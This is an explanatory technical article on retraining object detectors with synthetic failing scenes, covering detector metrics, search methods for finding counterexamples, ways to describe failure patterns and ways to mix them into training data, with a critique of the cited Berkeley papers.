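# Retraining object detectors on synthetic scenes that made them fail

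## What does it mean to retrain a detector on scenes that made it fail?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find other vehicles, and farm robots use them to find fruit. A detector learns from images with a correct box around every object, and it often does badly in situations those images rarely show.

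Retraining on failing scenes uses a simulator to find and repair a detector's weak spots. A scene is one configuration of objects, camera, light and weather, which the simulator renders as one image. A program can try thousands of scenes, keep those in which the detector misses a car or reports one that isn't there, and add them to the training data. The kept scenes are called counterexamples, the search for them is called falsification, and the whole procedure is called counterexample-guided augmentation.

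Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues at Berkeley named this approach in their 2018 paper, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*. They trained squeezeDet, a real-time detector for driving, on 1,500 rendered road images. Its precision and recall were both above 98% on 750 further images from the same generator. They then used that generator to collect, with each search method they tried, 1,500 more images on which the same detector did badly.

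### Scoring a detector

Whether a detector failed on an image depends on when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_t$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cap B_t)}{\mathrm{area}(B_p \cup B_t)}$$

The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly recognition contest that ran until 2012, required an IoU above 0.5 for a match, according to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Dreossi and colleagues use the same threshold. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, a predicted box of the same size placed 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 square pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the predicted box matches. At 40 pixels off, the areas are 3,000 and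 7,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the box no longer matches. A box of the right size can be off sideways by almost a third of its width and still match.

The class has to match as well as the position, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) states. Each true object can be matched to only one box. The VOC organisers went through the boxes from most to least confident and counted five boxes on one car as one correct detection and four false ones.

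A correct box is a true positive (TP), a box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and an object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A detector can have perfect recall and low precision on the same image. In *Scenic*, a paper on a language for describing scenes, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) report a rendered image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which squeezeDet detected three cars. Recall was 100%, but precision was 33.3% because only one of the three detections was correct.

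Both numbers also depend on a confidence cut-off, below which the evaluator ignores boxes. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence. The evaluator ranks all the boxes of a class by confidence, goes down the list recomputing precision and recall at each box, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose there are three cars and four boxes, ranked correct, correct, false, correct. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct boxes, and in the simplest version of the calculation AP is the mean of these values, 0.92. If the false box were ranked first, the values would be 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, and AP would fall to 0.64. Precision over all four boxes is 0.75 in both cases. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes.

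A detector can have a high AP and still produce many false boxes. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026) found that the detector RT-DETR-L reached an AP of 0.95 at IoU 0.5. When they counted every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, its precision was 0.22, with 5,061 false boxes and 1,466 correct ones. Most of the false boxes ranked low by confidence, so they barely lowered AP.

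Dreossi and colleagues also report "average precision", but they mean the precision of each image, averaged over the images. Their measure doesn't rank detections, and it gives an image with one car as much weight as an image with three. Their figures are therefore not comparable with AP figures from other papers.

### What counts as a counterexample

Dreossi and colleagues treat an image as a counterexample if its precision or its recall is below 0.75. For an image with three cars, the rule works out like this:

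| Detector's output | Precision | Recall | Counterexample? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three correct boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Two correct boxes, one car missed | 1.00 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Three correct boxes and one false box | 0.75 | 1.00 | No |
| Three correct boxes and two false boxes | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Two correct boxes, and a third with an IoU of 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |

Three correct boxes plus one false box give a precision of exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so the image passes. A misplaced box counts as a false positive and also leaves its car without a match.

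The 0.75 threshold allows almost no errors here because the group's generator puts only one, two or three cars in an image. Any missed car lowers recall to 0.67 or less. Even if every car is found, one false box lowers precision to 0.5 in an image with one car and to 0.67 in an image with two. The only error that passes is one false box in an image with three cars, all of them found. With twelve cars in an image, a detector could miss three and still meet the same threshold.

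So a scene that counts as a counterexample in one paper may not count as one in another, even with the same threshold. The confidence cut-off also matters. At a cut-off of 0.05, RT-DETR-L averaged about 28 false boxes per orchard image, and most of those images would probably have failed the test. The rule also doesn't account for consequences, so a missed car straight ahead counts the same as one far down the road.

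### The loop

The search runs over scene parameters, the numbers and categories that fix a scene. Dreossi and colleagues have 14 of them, which cover the road background, the cars and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Choose values for the scene parameters, either at random or with a bias towards values that caused trouble before.
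2. Render the image.
3. Run the detector on it.
4. Compare the detector's boxes with the true ones.
5. If precision or recall is below the threshold, keep the image together with its labels and parameters. Otherwise discard it.
6. Once there are enough kept images, add them to the training set and train the detector again.

The process can repeat with the retrained detector until its accuracy is good enough or the search stops finding failures.

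The true boxes show that the detector failed, and they later serve as the correct answers in training. Nobody has to label the boxes by hand, because the program that draws a car already has the car's position and size. The 2018 generator pastes one of 36 car pictures onto one of 35 road backgrounds and scales it for distance, so the correct box follows from the picture's position and size.

People have to draw the boxes on camera images by hand. Everingham and colleagues tried using crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but found the quality too low. They relied on trained annotators instead, who eventually spent about half their time checking annotations. Some situations are also hard to photograph. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a car accident.

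A simulator's automatic labels can be accurate but still bad for training. If one car is completely hidden behind another, the simulator can still supply an accurate box for it, but a detector that misses the hidden car hasn't made a mistake. Adding that image to the training data would reward guessing. The 2018 generator runs several checks to make sure that the cars it renders are visible.

### Where the idea comes from

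The loop comes from program synthesis, the field that tries to get computers to write programs from a specification. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented SKETCH, a language in which the programmer leaves holes in a program and the computer fills them in. In a small example from *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the programmer writes `y = x * ??` and requires that `y` equal `x + x` for every input `x`, so the computer should fill the hole with 2.

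SKETCH fills its holes by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A generator proposes a value that works for all the inputs recorded so far, and a checker searches for an input on which that value fails. If the first recorded input is 0, every constant works, so the generator might propose 5. The checker then returns the input 1, where the program gives 5 but should give 2. Only the constant 2 works for both 0 and 1, so the generator proposes it next. The checker finds no input on which 2 fails, and the search ends.

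In larger problems too, a small set of awkward inputs is often enough to determine the whole program. Solar-Lezama reports that for one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesizer worked out more than a thousand 32-bit constants after trying only 600 candidates. Dreossi and colleagues present their method as an instance of CEGIS, with the neural network in place of the program. The 2006 and 2018 papers also share an author, Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley.

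Retraining a detector lacks a guarantee that CEGIS provides. In CEGIS, every new candidate works on every counterexample the checker has returned, so an old mistake can't come back. If no such candidate exists, the synthesizer reports that the sketch has no solution. Training a network, by contrast, lowers the average error over the whole training set, so the network can still fail on the images added to fix it. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, list this among the main differences between synthesis and machine learning: synthesis requires a program that agrees with every example, while machine learning tolerates some misclassification and noisy data to keep the overall loss low.

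Retraining on failure scenes also relies on a weaker checker than program synthesis does. The checker in SKETCH is a solver that covers every input up to a fixed size, so if it finds no counterexample, the program is correct within that bound. The 2006 loop must also end, because an input of *m* bits has only 2^*m* possible values and each can be a counterexample at most once. Jha and Seshia point out that this guarantee can fail even in synthesis if the set of candidate programs is infinite. A search through scenes only samples them, and many scene parameters vary continuously. If it finds no failures, that shows only that failures have become hard to find with that search and budget, not that none are left.

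Only a heuristic about data survives the transfer. Dreossi and colleagues argue that counterexamples contain information the detector didn't pick up from its original training set, whereas ordinary augmentation adds cropped, flipped or blurred copies of old images regardless of what the detector has already learned. Roboticists now make much the same argument. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) contrasts targeted augmentation, which starts from a model's actual weaknesses, with generic random augmentation. Its suggestions for perception errors include new viewpoints, lighting, occlusions and backgrounds.

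### Two methods that look similar

Pixel-level adversarial training also uses a network's own failures. It changes the pixel values of an existing image until the network gets the image wrong, then trains the network on the altered version. A search through scene parameters instead changes things that have a meaning in the application, such as where a car stands. For example, in *VERIFAI*, a paper on a toolkit for such searches, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) varied the positions and orientations of the objects in a simulated roadblock, along with the colour of a broken-down car. They found that the network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange, and the simulated vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can understand that failure, and it could also happen with a real camera.

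Hard-example mining searches existing data and gives more weight to the examples the network gets wrong. One variety, hard negative mining, adds targeted negative examples to reduce false positives. Unlike mining, a simulator can produce a scene that nobody photographed, as long as its parameters can express it.

### What a successful repair has to do

A successful repair fixes the failure class, keeps accuracy elsewhere, and carries over to camera images.

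The failure class is the set of scenes that share the features behind a failure, such as one car partly hidden by another. Fremont and colleagues recommend finding out which features caused a failure and generating a broader range of scenes around them before retraining, because the network may otherwise overfit to one picture. Testing the retrained network requires new scenes from the same class, since a good score on images it trained on is weak evidence that it handles the class better.

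Retraining on these scenes can reduce accuracy on ordinary images because it shifts the training data towards unusual cases. For example, a detector that learned to report a second car behind every car it detects would do well on scenes with hidden cars. It would also report many cars that aren't there on ordinary streets, which only a test on ordinary images would reveal.

The hardest requirement is that the detector work on camera images. Dreossi and colleagues trained and tested only on synthetic images, so that both sets came from the same source, and left real road images to future work. A detector can pass every test inside a simulator by learning a rendering artifact, a visual regularity found only in the simulator's images. Even a detector that avoids this usually loses accuracy when it moves from rendered training images to camera images, a loss known as the synthetic-to-real gap.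 The size of the gap depends heavily on which synthetic images are used. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), the driving detector DETR3D reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 48.8 after training on camera images from the target region. Training on generated images of that region, plus a second generated set, gave 45.5, and the second set alone gave 29.4.

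## How does the search find and describe failing scenes?

A search can only find failures that its scene parameters can express. The 2018 generator by Dreossi and colleagues is limited to 35 road backgrounds (deserts, forests, freeways) and 36 car pictures, all front or rear views. For each background, a person draws a trapezoid over the stretch of road where cars may stand and sets how large a car should look at its near and far edges. The program can then paste a car anywhere inside the trapezoid and interpolate its size. A car that would be 200 pixels wide at the near edge and 40 at the far edge is 120 pixels wide halfway between them.

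Four of the 14 scene parameters choose the background and up to three car pictures, six give each car a sideways position x and a depth z, and four set the look of the whole image. None moves the sun, adds rain or turns a car sideways. The search can't find that a detector fails in low sun unless one of the 35 backgrounds shows it, and even then the parameters would record only which background was used.

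Dreossi and colleagues also define a distance between two scenes $m$ and $m'$, to measure how varied a set of scenes is:

$$d(m, m') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[m_i \neq m'_i] \; + \; \lVert m_{5:14} - m'_{5:14} \rVert$$

The sum counts the mismatches among the four categories (the background and the three car pictures). The second term is the straight-line distance over the ten numbers. In the paper's example, two images share a road and both car pictures, but one car has moved from (0.50, 0.41) to (0.20, 0.80), so the images are 0.48 apart. A third image, with another road and one different car, is 2.0 away from the first. Any change of background adds 1, so two similar forest roads are as far apart as a forest road and an indoor car park.

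### Four ways to draw scenes

Uniform random sampling gives every setting the same chance of being chosen. For each scene, the program picks a background and cars and draws each number from its range, independently of earlier scenes. By chance, some regions end up crowded and others empty.

Low-discrepancy sampling avoids those clumps and gaps. In an earlier paper on the same kind of generator, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, define the discrepancy of a box $J$ inside the parameter space as

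$$D(J, X) = \left| \frac{\#(J)}{m} - \mathrm{vol}(J) \right|$$

where $\#(J)$ is how many of the $m$ sampled points fall in the box and $\mathrm{vol}(J)$ is the box's share of the whole volume. If 8 of 10 points lie in the left half of the space, that half has a discrepancy of 0.3. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps the worst such value small over all boxes.

The 2018 experiments use the Halton sequence. To get the *n*th value for one parameter, the program writes *n* in a prime base and puts its digits in reverse order after the point. Base 2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9. With two parameters, the first scenes are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9). Each further parameter uses the next prime. A fourteenth parameter would use 43, and its first 42 values would climb in steps of 1/43, so an even spread over many parameters takes a lot of scenes.

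Spreading test positions evenly across a scene makes a detector's blind spots easy to see. In 2017 the group placed one Honda Civic at 1,000 positions on a country road, using a Halton sequence to spread them evenly. The detector squeezeDet did badly when the car was on the right at middle distance. The blind spot of YOLO, a general-purpose detector, was on the far left, and its confidence fell as the car moved away.

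Cross-entropy sampling uses the detector's results to decide where to look next:

1. Draw a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, which starts out broad.
2. Run the detector and rank the scenes by how badly it did.
3. Keep the worst scenes, for instance the worst tenth.
4. Change the distribution so that the kept scenes become as likely as possible.
5. Draw the next batch from the new distribution.

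For a categorical feature, the fourth step sets each value's probability to that value's share of the kept scenes. If six of ten kept scenes show the same forest road, the probability of that road rises from 1/35 to 0.6. The search soon concentrates on a few regions where the detector does badly, and its counterexamples tend to resemble one another.

The last method draws uniformly but requires every counterexample to be at least 0.5 away from all the others. Under the distance formula, any two scenes with a different background or a different car are already at least 1 apart, so the rule can only reject a scene that repeats the background and all the cars of an earlier one. With three cars there are 35 × 36³ combinations, about 1.6 million, so uniform draws will hardly ever repeat one. With a single car there are 1,260, and some repeats will occur. In theory, the constraint should therefore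 change little.

### What each method found, and at what cost

Dreossi and colleagues ran these methods, and a sampler narrowed using error tables (explained later in this section), against their original squeezeDet. Precision and recall here are the original detector's averages over the counterexample images that each method found.

| Method | Seconds per counterexample | Found in 10,000 iterations | Precision / recall on them |
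| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 30 | 103 | 0.62 / 0.74 |
| Halton | 92 | 287 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Cross-entropy | not reported | not reported | 0.37 / 0.49 |
| Uniform, minimum distance 0.5 | 55 | 96 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Narrowed by error tables | not reported | 329 | not reported |

Only about 1% of uniform draws produced a counterexample. Cross-entropy sampling found much worse failures than the other methods, as expected, because it keeps moving towards the lowest scores. The distance-constrained scenes produced milder failures than the plain uniform ones, which is odd if the constraint rarely rejects anything. Perhaps the failures are concentrated in a few combinations of road and car, or perhaps the code enforces a stricter constraint than the formula states.

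The reported times and yields are inconsistent. Uniform sampling found 103 counterexamples at 30 seconds each, which comes to about 52 minutes, or 0.3 seconds per iteration. Halton sampling found 287 at 92 seconds each, which comes to over seven hours, or 2.6 seconds per iteration. Yet a Halton point takes almost no time to compute, and rendering and detection take the same time whichever method picked the scene. Dreossi and colleagues say Halton sampling takes longer because diversity requires more iterations, but by their own yields it needed 35 iterations per counterexample, while uniform sampling needed 97. The times and yields probably come from runs under different conditions, so I wouldn't choose a sampler based on either.

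### Searching with feedback

VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues released in 2019, offers these methods through one interface and lets the user describe the scenes in Scenic. The group classifies samplers as passive if they ignore earlier results and active if they use them. Uniform sampling, Halton sequences and direct sampling from a Scenic program are passive. The group also lists simulated annealing as passive, although the standard algorithm uses the score of each trial. The active samplers are cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. The group recommends passive samplers for finding varied counterexamples and active ones for finding many similar counterexamples quickly.

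Bayesian optimisation builds a cheap statistical model of the detector's score and consults it before rendering anything. In the 2017 version, a Gaussian process predicts for every possible scene $u$ a score $\mu(u)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(u)$, and the program renders the scene with the lowest value of

$$\mu_{t-1}(u) - \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(u)$$

Suppose $\beta_t^{1/2}$ is 2. A scene with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets $0.6 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. A scene with a predicted score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets $0.7 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.3$. The program tries the second scene first because its predicted score is much more uncertain, even though it looks less likely to fail.

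Active samplers need a graded score. Per-image precision and recall work poorly when an image holds at most three cars, because they take only a few values and most scenes score a perfect 1. The 2017 search used the network's output score, which varies continuously and can fall before the detector misses the car.

Engineers still use VerifAI's two active samplers. *D4+* (2025) applies both, through Scenic and the driving simulator CARLA, to find dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles. Genetic search also uses feedback. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) render the inside of a car and vary details such as the seat belt, a suitcase, a baby seat and the driver's build. Their program changes single parameters of earlier scenes or recombines two scenes, then keeps the scenes that produce the most wrong answers and differ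 most from the rest. It measures difference with a formula close to the 2018 one, adding mismatched categories to scaled differences between numbers.

Sorokin and Friedl compared a genetic search with random search on models that answer questions about an image rather than predict boxes. Gemini 2.5 Flash got at least one answer wrong in 60% of the scenes from the genetic search and in 38% of the random ones. For more serious failures, with a weighted score threshold of 0.8, the rates were 15.2% and 1.5%. But when Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failures into clusters of similar images, both searches had reached every cluster for all three public models on this task, so the genetic search did not find more kinds of failure than random search.

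They also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real vehicle. The company's prototype performed equally well on the rendering and the photograph for 89% of the features. That figure includes all the features it got right both times, so the share of failures on the renderings that also occur on the photographs could be quite different.

### Error tables

A list of counterexamples is more useful if they have something in common. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It inserted generated objects into the same street scenes several times with different settings. Certain scenes almost always led to missed objects, while most never did.

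Dreossi and colleagues look for patterns in the failing scenes with an error table, which has one row per scene and one column per feature. A row might record a Toyota in a tunnel, with brightness 0.9, x = 0.2 and z = 0.9. Some columns are scene parameters that the sampler can set directly. Others are descriptions that a person has added to the library, such as "forest" or "white car". To act on a pattern in the descriptions, someone has to work out which backgrounds and car pictures they refer to.

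For features without a natural order, like car model or type of road, the program counts which combinations occur together most often. It limits the size of the combinations because the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Among 500 counterexamples, the combination of a forest road, one white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. The group summarized this as the detector missing white cars driving away on forest roads.

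The combination appears in 13 of the 500 failing scenes, or 2.6%. If it also appears in 2.6% of all sampled scenes, the detector fails on it no more often than on other scenes. Showing that the detector is worse at these scenes requires the same count for the scenes that passed.

### What a principal component can show

Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis for features that have an order, such as brightness or position. The first principal component is the direction in which a set of points varies most, expressed as one value per parameter. For the 500 counterexamples, the largest values were 0.74 for the x position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

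The paper interprets these values in two opposite ways. It first defines a small value as a sign that the detector is sensitive to that parameter, and a large value as a "don't care", meaning that the parameter can take any value without ending the failure. But shortly afterwards the group takes the large values for position, brightness and contrast to mean that the detector is not robust to changes in them, and sets the sampler to vary those most. In a later experiment the x position again has the largest value, 0.77, and the group concludes that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the image settings than to the arrangement of the cars.

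Either reading can be right, depending on the failure. Take two parameters, x and brightness, that the sampler draws independently and uniformly:

| Ranges | Detector fails | Variance of x among failures | Variance of brightness among failures | First component follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 to 1 | If brightness is above 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.001 | x |
| Both 0 to 1 | If brightness is below 0.05 or above 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.226 | Brightness |
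| x 0 to 1, brightness 0 to 0.5 | At random | 0.083 | 0.021 | x |

Brightness alone causes the failures in the first two rows, but the component follows x in one and brightness in the other. In the last row neither parameter matters, and the component follows x only because the sampler varied x over a wider range.

Dividing the variance among failures by the variance among all sampled scenes fixes this. For x the ratio is 1 in every row, so the failures are spread over x just as the scenes were. For brightness it is 0.01, 2.7 and 1, which correctly identifies the two rows where brightness matters. Comparing the averages as well would show whether the failures are bright or dark. The group describes taking the leading singular vector of the matrix of samples, but unless the program subtracts the averages first, that vector can largely reflect the average scene instead of the spread.

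A more direct approach is to compare the detector's errors at different values of a parameter, across all the scenes. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) does this with analysis of variance. For each parameter, it groups the scenes by value and computes the statistic $F$, which is the variance of the loss between groups divided by the variance within them. An $F$ near 1 means the parameter has no visible effect on the loss.

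To test the method, Sarkar deliberately trained a shape classifier on flawed images, which tied each shape to a horizontal position and showed only a few orientations. The $F$ values for orientation (45.9) and horizontal position (2.1) were both statistically significant. But size had an $F$ of 5.8, although Sarkar had planted no flaw there. Some values of a parameter may be harder than others, so a high $F$ doesn't prove there is a gap in the training data. The test also examines one parameter at a time, so it could miss a failure that occurs only with both a white car and a forest road.

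The error tables sped up the search despite the flaws in the analysis. The most frequent cars among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of detail that the detector mistook for cars. After the group narrowed the sampler to the settings the analysis had picked out, 10,000 iterations produced 329 counterexamples, three times as many as uniform sampling. Halton sampling produced 287 without using any earlier counterexamples. The group didn't test the counting and the principal components separately, so the gain may come entirely from the choice of cars and backgrounds.

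### Rules that go back into the program

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, turn the description of a failure into a new scene generator. They start with a scenario program, a short Scenic program that defines a probability distribution over scenes. The program fixes some parameters, gives others a range, and excludes unwanted scenes with `require` statements. The video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA-V) renders the images.

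For each of four scenarios they proceeded as follows:

1. Sample 950 scenes from the program, render them and run squeezeDet, which they had trained on 10,000 other GTA-V images.
2. Label a scene correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is above 0.8, and incorrect otherwise. With one to three cars this gives the same verdicts as the 0.75 threshold of 2018.
3. Learn rules that predict the label from the scene parameters.
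4. Write a failure rule into the program, generate 500 new images and count how many fail.

Kim and colleagues learned the rules in two ways. A decision tree splits the scenes with a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the tree is a rule. The anchors method starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the outcome the same while everything else varies. This takes many trials, so they ran it on a random forest, a fast model they had trained to predict the label from the parameters without rendering the scene. They also tried each method with extra information about which neurons in the detector were active, making four methods per scenario.

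| Scenario | Best failure rule | Failure rate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car cutting across a traffic island | Car model Pranger, at most 8.84 m away, map coordinate x at most −200.76 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | Nearer car under 11.3 m away, after 7:30, any weather but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | Before 8:00, "neutral" weather, first car's heading at most 218°, little red in the third car's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
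| Car swerving into the lane while another drifts over the centre line | Three specific car models, two of them in narrow colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

To apply the first rule, Kim and colleagues lowered the maximum distance in the program from 20 metres to 8.84, fixed the car model and added a `require` line for the coordinate. The result is surprising because one would expect a detector to do better on a close car. A person can read and check the rule, then generate as many such scenes as they like.

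Each figure in the last column is the best of four methods, and not every method helped. In the fourth scenario, one decision tree produced a program with a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the original 10.4%. But with 500 images, sampling error is only about two percentage points, so picking the best of four can't account for increases of 17 to 53 points.

The rules cover only a small share of the failures. The Pranger is one of 14 car models, so at most about 7% of the first scenario's scenes can satisfy the rule. Even if 87% of those fail, they make up only 6% of all scenes, which is less than a fifth of the 34.7% that fail. The fourth scenario's rule is narrower still and fits roughly one scene in 180,000 if models and colours are uniform. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rules had very low recall, sometimes zero. They also report that the best rules cover 69% to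 96% of the original feature space, which can't be the share of scenes that satisfy them. Training images from the first refined program would include many nearby Prangers but miss most of that scenario's failures.

A rule can also miss the real cause if the cause isn't among the parameters. GTA-V sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera that no program had specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data on these pedestrians and no way to remove them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why the anchors method did poorly in the second scenario. They add in the paper's supplement that they also had no access to the game's map data. They couldn't write "in the left lane" and had to position cars relative to other cars, which made the larger programs hard to read. In the fourth scenario they fixed the camera's location and placed every car by its offset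 from it, so a rule found there may not hold even one street away.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the refined programs to retrain the detector, but they didn't try it.

### Searching without a simulator

Several recent projects replace the simulator with an image generator, which can produce things nobody has modelled. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real driving photographs and uses a diffusion model, a type of neural image generator, to edit one feature at a time. It searches a tree of features from general to specific. One test checks that a driving network doesn't accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Replacing that vehicle caused errors, so the search next changed only its colour or only its type, and then tried particular colours and types. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to errors, and so did many trucks.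 Teal wasn't in the original tree, but a second model found it by answering questions about the failing images.

*AutoODD* (2025) uses a Bayesian approach to audit a system that detects other aircraft. A language model works with five categories: time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. These allow 1,440 combinations, which can all be listed but are a lot to test with one video each.

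Other projects generate images without a guided search over parameters. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), 6.58% of adversarially generated car images caused a detection failure. Some of the generated images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, so failing on them doesn't necessarily mean a detector would fail on a real road. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues generated 5,453 aerial images covering 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather, then computed AP separately for each scene type. Urban and industrial scenes were the recurring weak points for three kinds of vehicle detector.

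Scenes made without a simulator don't come with automatic bounding boxes. Panev and colleagues had vision-language models propose boxes and people accept or reject them, which took about one second per box, compared with 26 seconds to draw one by hand. Some simulators don't provide labels either. For those, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends that engineers manually label the images from the search before retraining.

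## How are failing scenes turned into training data?

The simplest method is to add the failing images to the old training set. Dreossi and colleagues did this when they compared their search methods. For each method, they added 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 original images, so counterexamples made up a third of the new training set. They kept another 750 counterexamples for testing.

Adding images makes it harder to tell why a detector improved. Dreossi and colleagues trained every detector for 65 passes through its training set, so the original detector processed 97,500 images and the retrained ones 146,250. Part of any improvement could come from the extra training, or from having more images of any kind. The natural comparison would be to add 750 ordinary images from the same generator instead.

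Fremont and colleagues replace some old images instead of enlarging the training set. Every detector within an experiment also gets the same number of training steps, so only the content of the training set differs. They argue that synthetic images are plentiful and the cost of training is the real limit, so it is important to choose the best images for a set of a given size. The drawback is that some ordinary images must be removed.

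### How much the failure class grows

Suppose a failure class makes up a fraction $e$ of the old training set, and an engineer replaces a randomly chosen share $a$ of the images with scenes from that class. The new frequency of the class is

$$e' = e(1-a) + a$$

The first term is what remains of the class after the random removal, and the second is the new scenes. If $e$ is 1% and $a$ is 5%, the new frequency is $0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.05$, or 5.95%. In a set of 5,000 images, the class starts with 50 images, loses two or three and gains 250. It becomes about six times as common, while everything else only falls from 99% of the set to about 94%.

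If the engineer adds scenes instead, and $r$ is their number relative to the original set, the new frequency is $(e+r)/(1+r)$. For a class that starts at 1%:

| Change to the training set | Targeted share of the new set | New frequency of the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace 5% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Replace 10% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Add 8% of the original number | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Add 50% of the original number | 33.3% | 34% |

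The two Berkeley papers define the mixing ratio differently. Dreossi and colleagues give it relative to the original set, so their ratio of 0.50 corresponds to the last row of the table. Fremont and colleagues give it as a share of the whole training set.

Both formulas hold only if every new scene belongs to the failure class. If only 80% of them do, replacing 5% of the set raises the class's share to 4.95%, not 5.95%.

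### What the change does to the loss

Training lowers the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the detector's boxes are. If the failure class has frequency $f$, the average is

$$L = (1-f)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + f\,L_{\text{failing}}$$

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on ordinary scenes and 2 on failing ones. If 1% of scenes are failing ones, they contribute 0.02 to a total loss of 0.119, or 17%. If 5.95% are, they contribute 0.119 to a total of 0.213, or 56%. Fixing the failure then reduces the total more than small improvements everywhere else. As the detector learns the new scenes, their loss falls, and so does their share of the total.

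An engineer could get the same average without rendering anything by multiplying the loss on the old images of the class by a weight $w$. To match a rise from 1% to 5.95%, $w$ has to be about 6.3. Oversampling those images, so that they appear 6.3 times as often, has the same effect on the average. But with either method the detector trains on only 50 different images of the class, whereas replacement gives it almost 300.

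### Why weighting may not last

Loss weights can lose their effect once a network fits its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images were classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. After a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, networks with different weights gave the same label to 82% of the test images. Runs that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 78%.

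The reason lies in the shape of the usual classification loss. For an example on the correct side of the decision boundary, the loss is roughly $e^{-sm}$, where $m$ is the example's distance from the boundary and $s$ is the overall size of the network's parameters. A weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}$$

so it acts as if the example were closer to the boundary by $\ln w / s$. For a weight of 6.3 that is 0.92 when $s$ is 2, but 0.018 when $s$ is 100. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making $s$ larger, and the effect of the weight fades away. The boundary then depends on where the nearest examples lie, and not on how much each one counts.

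Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Their bound on the distance to the final boundary shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Weights can therefore still matter throughout a practical training run. The paper also shows that weights have a permanent effect when no boundary separates the training data.

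A detector may well stop training while its example weights still matter. squeezeDet was trained for 65 passes over the data in one of the Berkeley experiments and about 50 in another, while Byrd and Lipton found that some networks took up to 200 to settle. In their experiments, an L2 penalty, which keeps parameters small, restored part of the weighting's effect, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, apparently did too. This theory also doesn't cover box positions, which a detector predicts along with classes. I expect weighting to have some effect on a detector, but how much would depend on settings unrelated to the failure.

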